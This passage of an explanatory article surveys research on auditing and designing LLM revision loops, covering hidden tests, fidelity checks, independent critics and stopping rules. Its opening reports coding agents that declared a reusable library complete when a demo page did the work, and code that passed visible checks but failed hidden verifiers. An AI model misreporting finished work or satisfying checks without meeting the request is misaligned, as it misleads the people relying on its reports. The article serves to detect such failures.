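In seven of those 11, the demonstration page did at least part of the work that the library was supposed to do. Some libraries contained unused code, and one run produced no library at all. The agents still reported that the library was complete. The brief explicitly called for reusable parts, so the agents did not preserve its intent, and the score did not reflect this failure.

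Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the library and running the tests again. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the code for resizing columns disabled. In another run with the same original score, disabling the equivalent code made 12 of the 29 fail. The study covers a single task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the check is easy to run and works on any part of a program that is supposed to be necessary.

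### Fifteen runs that passed the visible checks

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a loop stops as soon as its output passes the available checks. Their system, FORGE, has Claude Opus 4.8 write Java code for robot controllers, then extracts mathematical models from the code and passes them to three verifiers. Dafny checks whether each operation meets its contract, FDR4 looks for states in which the controller would get stuck or loop forever, and Isabelle proves properties of the whole set of states.

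In the main experiment, the model received feedback from every stage. All 15 runs, five for each of three controllers, passed every stage within two or three iterations. In a second set of 15 runs, the system still ran the verifiers but hid their results from the model, which received feedback only on whether the code compiled, followed the coding rules and could be converted into the formal models. Each loop stopped when those checks passed, after one or two iterations, and all 15 final programs failed at least one verifier.

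Dafny rejected 11 of the programs, FDR4 rejected seven and Isabelle rejected five. In eight cases only one verifier rejected the program, so removing that verifier would have let the program pass. The visible checks were not a substitute for verification.

Some failures are quirks of the formal models rather than faults that would affect a robot, so the 15 programs were not necessarily all dangerous. Wei and colleagues describe a controller that Isabelle rejected because its final state had no outgoing action, although the Java program behaved harmlessly. Adding an action that does nothing fixed the problem. In another test, every first draft of the smallest controller contained a name that clashed with a reserved word.

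In the main experiment, the verifiers were no longer hidden checks once the model could see their results. Those 15 programs have the properties that the verifiers test, which is valuable, but no other verifier was held back to check them for other faults.

FORGE's first templates generated some proof obligations that were true by definition, so a program could pass without the verifier proving anything about it. A loop that relied on such a check would have reported success on its first iteration. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit for such obligations.

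### How to audit a pass

The first step is to keep some tests out of the revision loop. The reviser shouldn't see them or their results, and nobody should use them to choose between versions. They should cover the requested change and the behaviour that should have stayed the same. The auditor runs them once, on the final version. If the result leads to another revision, the next audit needs new tests.

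When a fix fails a hidden test, someone still has to read the request, because the test may check for more than the request specified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a fix for a crash caused by an invalid date. The fix returned the user's input, as the program already did for other invalid dates, but the hidden test rejected it. The paper also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models couldn't solve reliably. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

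Tests that a model generates for the audit have the same weakness. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the tests that were best at rejecting wrong patches rejected 88.6% of them but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If 80 out of 100 patches were correct, these tests would reject about 18 of the 20 wrong patches and 40 of the correct ones, so more than two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks from a specification, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks.

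Comparing a patch with the developers' own solution has limits too. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review a study of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong. Generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the developers' solution. The researchers inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. An audit therefore needs an "unclear" category, since labelling such cases right or wrong would be guesswork.

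The second step is to compare what the final version does with the request. For code, this can mean making a claim inventory of the request and matching each requirement to the part of the program that meets it. The inventory for the data table would have listed "reusable library", and disabling the library would have tested that requirement.

For formal statements, a computer can do part of the comparison. Hirtz and colleagues took 91 of their translations that had compiled and passed the independent judge, and tried to prove each one equivalent to a human translation of the same problem. They succeeded for 70. In eight cases the human version was faulty or unfinished, and in 11 nobody could settle the question. One translation was clearly wrong because it used subtraction that stops at zero, the same feature of Lean that makes back-translation into English unreliable.

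The researchers excluded the remaining case because its equivalence proof proved each theorem separately. Any two provable theorems are logically equivalent in this sense, however different their subjects, so a valid check has to derive each statement from the other. It also needs a reference translation, which a new theorem won't have. Without one, a round trip through English can reveal some errors, but not all.

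The third step is to count what moved. The auditor saves the first draft and the final version of every item, removes anything that shows which is which, and has the same judge label both. The counts then go into a table like this:

| | Final version right | Final version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First draft rejected, final version accepted | repaired | only accepted |
| First draft right | kept | broken |
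| First draft accepted, so the loop should have stopped | should be unchanged | should be unchanged |

An item can belong in more than one row, as when a critic rejects a draft that was already right. The bottom row checks the audit itself. If versions in that row have changed, either the drafts came from separate runs or the loop didn't stop when it should have. If the versions are identical but their labels differ, the judge is inconsistent. Dai and colleagues' 17 unexplained changes would have appeared in this row.

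The top row shows whether the loop is worth running. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with Claude, eight of the newly accepted patches were right and 14 were wrong. A developer who receives those 22 patches has to find the wrong ones when they all look finished. If the loop had returned the failed drafts with their error messages, the developer would at least have known that they needed more work.

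## Setting up a revision loop that keeps the content

An audit can catch a bad revision only after the loop has produced it. Whoever sets up the loop can prevent some of the damage by choosing what the reviser receives, how much it may rewrite, who criticises its work and which version the loop returns. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from translation and programming, where errors are easier to count than in reports or essays, so applying it to ordinary prose takes some guesswork.

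### Keep the source text and the brief in view

A reviser needs the source text to restore what an earlier round lost. Without the brief, it can also drift from the text's purpose, as in the chain where a text about ocean sensors became the universe's autobiography.

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on literary translations that models revised up to four times. The reviser normally had the original text. In one condition, it had only the translation and was told to improve the writing without changing the meaning. A model judge deducted one point for each minor error per thousand tokens, three for a major error and five for a critical one. After four rounds without the original, the accuracy score had fallen by 3.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.9 for Qwen3-235B. It fell by 0.2 and 0.4 when the reviser had the original and a general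 request to improve the translation. Fluency rose in both conditions.

The main argument against resending everything is length, because irrelevant files made GPT 5.4 lose more content in long editing jobs. Old discussion can usually be left out, but the source text, the brief and the record of requested changes are all relevant. Without the record, a reviser that can see the source text might restore something the critic had asked it to delete.

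### Local edits or a full rewrite

With local edits, the reviser returns only the passages it changes, so the rest can't drift. A full rewrite can fix problems that run through the whole text, such as a conclusion that no longer follows after a correction three paragraphs earlier.

Few studies make this comparison directly. *MemMend* (2026) revised answers to 886 questions both ways. Local patches scored 0.8 points higher on overlap with the reference answers, but a model judge's scores showed no clear difference. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) updated summaries of developing events. Local repairs helped most with concrete changes such as new figures, but fresh summaries scored higher overall because later news often changed the whole story.

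Tan and colleagues varied the size of the unit. Models translated by sentence, by paragraph or by document (up to about 2,000 words), then revised at each of the same three levels, which gives nine combinations. Even when the reviser returned one sentence, it saw the full original and the full translation. These are DeepSeek-V3's scores out of 100:

| First translation | Before revision | After four rounds by sentence | After four rounds by paragraph | After four rounds by document |
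|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | 80.5 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| By paragraph | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| By document | 85.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 87.3 |

Tan and colleagues recommend translating the whole document and then revising it sentence by sentence, mainly because this method is reliable. Across the nine models they tested, four rounds of revision raised scores by an average of 3.9 points when done by sentence, 4.0 by paragraph and 2.5 by document. But sentence-level revision never left a model below its starting score in any round, while both of the other methods sometimes did.

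Document-level revision probably gave weak results because most models edited very little. Six of the nine models changed less than 6% of the text when revising a whole document. The other three (GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) changed 19% to 26%, and all three scored higher than when they revised sentence by sentence. Revising sentence by sentence seems to help mainly by making the model reconsider every line.

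That is a good way to polish a draft, but it doesn't protect content the way a local edit does, because the models changed between 22% and 43% of the text. To protect content, the reviser should see the whole text and return only the passages the critic's comment concerns. If the comment calls for a new structure, a full rewrite is reasonable, but the editor should then check every claim in the inventory.

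### Specific comments or a general request

Tan and colleagues also compared ways of asking for a revision. DeepSeek-V3's scores changed as follows over four rounds:

| Request | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 |
| Fix only accuracy errors | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Fix only fluency errors | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |

A prompt that had the model list its errors before revising gained 3.5 points overall. The paper concludes that the general request is the best default, although Qwen3-235B gained more by listing errors first (3.5 points) than with the general request (2.6 points).

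Professional translators then assessed the output of four models, more than a million words in all. They preferred the general request overall for every model, but their accuracy scores are less encouraging:

| Model | Overall, general request | Accuracy, general request | Fluency, general request | Style and terminology, general request | Accuracy, errors listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
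| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | −0.6 |

The general request made translations from three of the four models less accurate. The model judge's ratings had shown most of the improvement in fluency, whereas the translators saw more of it in style and terminology for three models. Neither set of ratings showed much gain in adequacy, or how well a translation keeps the meaning. Listing errors first produced more accurate translations than the general request for all four models, though the differences were small.

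In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions, translators preferred the final version for fluency in 76.5% of passages and the first in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the final version in 50.0% and the first in 15.7%, but almost all of that lead came from Spanish. In German, they preferred the final version for accuracy in 14 of the 27 passages that weren't ties.

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, found a large benefit from specific comments. They had seven Qwen models translate requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. One requirement said that a projector's blackout blind must stay closed for the next five minutes. The smaller of two Qwen2.5 models in the table below wrote a formula that required the blind to be closed at *some* point in those five minutes. A separate component turned the formula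 back into English, which made the mismatch obvious. The comment explained that being closed for one instant was not enough, and the next formula was right.

In a further test, they replaced such comments with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again:

| Model | One attempt | Bare "try again" | Comment that names the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 17.5% | 44.0% |
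| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 89.9% | 99.5% |

Informative comments beat the bare retry by 9.6 to 26.5 points. The first column covers all 500 requirements and the others cover a smaller subset, so they are only roughly comparable, but extra attempts alone seem to have achieved very little.

The two studies appear to disagree about specific feedback because they tested different kinds. An instruction to fix only accuracy errors gives the type of error but not its location, so the reviser still has to find it. The translation models did this poorly when they listed errors themselves. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors where the judge found 643, and only 9% of its entries matched one of the judge's, even by broad category. Ye and Yin's comments came from comparing the formula with the requirement, and the comments nearly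 always identified the error correctly.

The measures of success also differ. A formula is either right or wrong, while a translation gets an overall score that rises with smoother phrasing. A literary translation nearly always has an awkward phrase, so a model given a general request can find something to improve. On accuracy alone, the translation results also tend to favour specific requests. No experiment has varied both the quality of the comments and the type of text, but a sensible working rule is to name the passage and the fault when the critic has evidence for it, and to keep general requests for polishing, with a check on the claims afterwards.

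### A critic that starts fresh

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides when it has finished.) They tested seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which sets jobs on a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. The 17 designs fall into four levels:

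| Level | What the harness does | Terminal-Bench, points gained | SWE-bench Verified, points gained | Cost, where 1 means no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Includes checking instructions in the first prompt | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| 1 | Sends reminders as the agent works | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| 2 | Sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.76 |
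| 3 | Has a separate critic test the result | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Human raters compared the results on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game, with those of agents that had no added checking. The win rate minus the loss rate was −3.2 percentage points at levels 0 and 1, 2.7 at level 2, and 13.2 to 23.8 at level 3.

The critic was a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which began with an empty context, ran its own tests and could not change the work. In one task, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in log files, and the pattern passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent used that failing case to fix it.

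Level 3 differs from level 2 in more than the critic's independence. Some level 2 designs told the agent that a verification pass had found the task incomplete when no such pass had taken place, which is another bare "try again". These designs cost at least about 50% more than no checking, and the gains varied widely by model. Level 3 added a new context, a different model and comments with evidence, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

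Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic the task and the agent's changes, but not the full record of the agent's work. Including the record helped on Terminal-Bench, gave mixed results on SWE-bench Verified and hurt performance on the visual tasks. It also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. The recommendation fits the essay-editing experiment, where a critic and reviser with the same history drifted furthest from human readers.

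### What a false rejection costs

When a critic rejects a sound text, the loop spends a round on it and may damage it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted both outcomes on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 correctly, then revised any answer that a critic rejected:

| Critic | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Final accuracy |
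|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 18 of 52 | 41 of 48 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 of 52 | 27 of 48 | 12 | 0 | 64% |

The model caught more errors when it reviewed itself, but it fixed fewer. It also did less harm than its false rejections might have caused, because it returned 15 of those 18 right answers unchanged. The three it did change all became wrong. Had every false rejection broken an answer, accuracy would have ended at 43%. (The other critic's record may flatter it slightly, since 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.)

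At the same rates, if 95 of 100 answers had been right to begin with, self-review would have fixed about one and broken five or six.

*MatSciBench* (2025) found a similar problem in materials science, where self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to a fault that wasn't there. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of six kinds of task in which agents damaged verified work after being told it was faulty.

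A cautious critic, by contrast, can miss many faults. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates a spreadsheet system that Dastidar's own company sells. The system's checker examined 397 finished tasks and flagged eight, all of them faulty, and the system then repaired six. The checker missed another 32 faulty tasks. It raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, but it did no visible harm because it raised no false alarms. When the model that had written the spreadsheets did the checking, the system repaired two tasks instead of six, although that was a single run.

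For a careful draft, a critic that is usually right when it objects is more useful than one that catches every problem. To reduce the damage from mistaken objections, the critic should have to quote the passage and give its evidence, and the reviser should be able to decline a comment and explain why. A person or a second critic can settle the declined comments.

### A second check on fidelity

A critic that judges quality isn't checking for missing claims, so the loop needs another check that compares each new version with the source text. This check should receive both texts and the record of requested changes, and report only the changes that weren't requested. It should also run on a different model from the reviser, because when Hirtz and colleagues added a rater to their Lean loop, the pass rate rose far more under that rater than under an independent judge.

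*Same Change, Different Meaning* tested how much the wording of such a check matters. Without a checklist, DeepSeek approved 60 of 77 rewrites that each contained a planted change of meaning. With a checklist covering qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and cause, it approved 1 of 78. Gemma approved 61 of 77 without the checklist and 19 of 80 with it. The checklist may also cause false rejections. With it, GLM accepted only 69 of 77 control texts in which nothing but a heading had changed. The study didn't test faithful rewrites of whole passages.

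The back-translation step in Ye and Yin's loop suggests another way to run the check. The component that describes each formula never sees the requirement, so it can't use it to fill in a missing condition. Verdicts based on its descriptions agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%). Two models that compared formulas with requirements directly agreed with them in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases, though on a different set. For prose, a model that hasn't seen the source text could list the claims in the new version, and a second model could compare that list with the inventory. This would keep the source text from influencing which claims the first model finds, but nobody seems to have tested it in a revision loop.

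### Which version to keep

The last version is often not the best one to return, so the loop should save every version with its scores. Suppose a loop produces these (the numbers are invented):

| Round | Critic's score | Claim retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (source text) | 6 | 100% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 9 | 70% |

If the editor sets a floor of 90% before the loop starts, the rule is

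$$t^* = \arg\max_t \{\, s_t : r_t \geq 0.90 \,\},$$

where $s_t$ is the critic's score and $r_t$ is claim retention. Only rounds 0 and 1 meet the floor, and round 1 has the higher score, so the loop keeps round 1 although round 3 scored highest.

A weighted average of the critic's score (as a share of 10) and retention is an alternative, but the result depends on weights that are hard to justify. If the two count equally, round 1 scores highest, with 0.85. If the critic's score counts double, round 2 scores highest, with 0.84, and the loop returns a text that has lost almost a fifth of its claims. With a floor, the editor has to decide in advance how much loss is tolerable. The editor still needs the veto on key claims and a limit on unrequested additions.

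When round 2 fails the floor, the reviser should go back to round 1 rather than build on the damaged text, and try again with the lost claims listed beside the critic's comment. *PatchWrite* (2026) applies the same principle to research papers. Each edit covers a limited stretch of text and replaces the current version only if the paper still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. In a test with planted faults, the system's preservation score was 1.00, compared with 0.00 without these limits. The researchers supplied the edits in that test, so it shows that the limits work but not how well a model would write them.

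### When to stop

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping the revision loop once the changes stay below a threshold for several rounds. This takes little compute and needs no critic. But a reviser can also stop changing a text because it is stuck. One of Ye and Yin's requirements was that a robot wait, collect food, deliver it and stay below a speed limit. From round 4 to round 10, the model returned the same formula, which covered only the waiting, even though the comments kept listing what was missing.

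Stopping the loop when the critic passes the text protects good work from further revision. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested small models that revise code. When the loop forced them to continue, nearly every extra round broke more programs than it fixed, and in one set-up the net losses were 6, 7 and 22 programs over three rounds. When each program left the loop as soon as it ran correctly, the total solved kept rising. This rule is weaker if the critic passes text too easily. When Ye and Yin made their checker wrongly accept 10% of faulty formulas, it ended up accepting 92.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's translations, but the share that were right fell from 76.0% to 62.5%.

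The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. This makes the cost predictable, and later rounds usually add little. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a second round of review raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%, while four rounds reached only 66.1%. Four critics reviewing the same version in a single round reached 65.8% and cost 19% less than four rounds. The second round didn't help every model. It raised one model's accuracy by almost 11 points and lowered another's by 2.4. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that stopping at a suitable threshold beat a fixed number of rounds, because gains shrink while the cost of each round stays about the same.

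The loop can end when a version passes both the quality critic and the fidelity check, with a cap of perhaps three rounds for most texts. If the loop reaches the cap, or the text stops changing while the critic still objects, the loop should return the best version above the floor and mark it as unresolved. The final revision also needs checking. In the standard version of Zhang and colleagues' level 3, the agent's response to the critic was accepted without another review, so the critic could not catch anything that response broke. For loops with several rounds, they told the critic to recheck requirements that had already passed.

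### Who reads the differences

The author is usually the best person to review the changes, because the brief may leave out what only the author knows. Ye and Yin had people read a plain-English description of each formula and either accept it or explain what was wrong. With the four strongest models, participants ended 154 of 160 sessions by accepting a formula, and they wrote only 102 corrections in total. They may have accepted some wrong formulas, but the effort was small enough for everyday use.

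Asking the author to approve a finished text is a poor check, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom edited the model's paragraph. *Same Change, Different Meaning* recommends showing the original passage beside the edited sentence. The review should start with the claims under veto, then cover unrequested changes and comments that the reviser declined. A specialist should check any claims that rely on expertise the author lacks, while the author checks whether the conclusion is still the one they meant.
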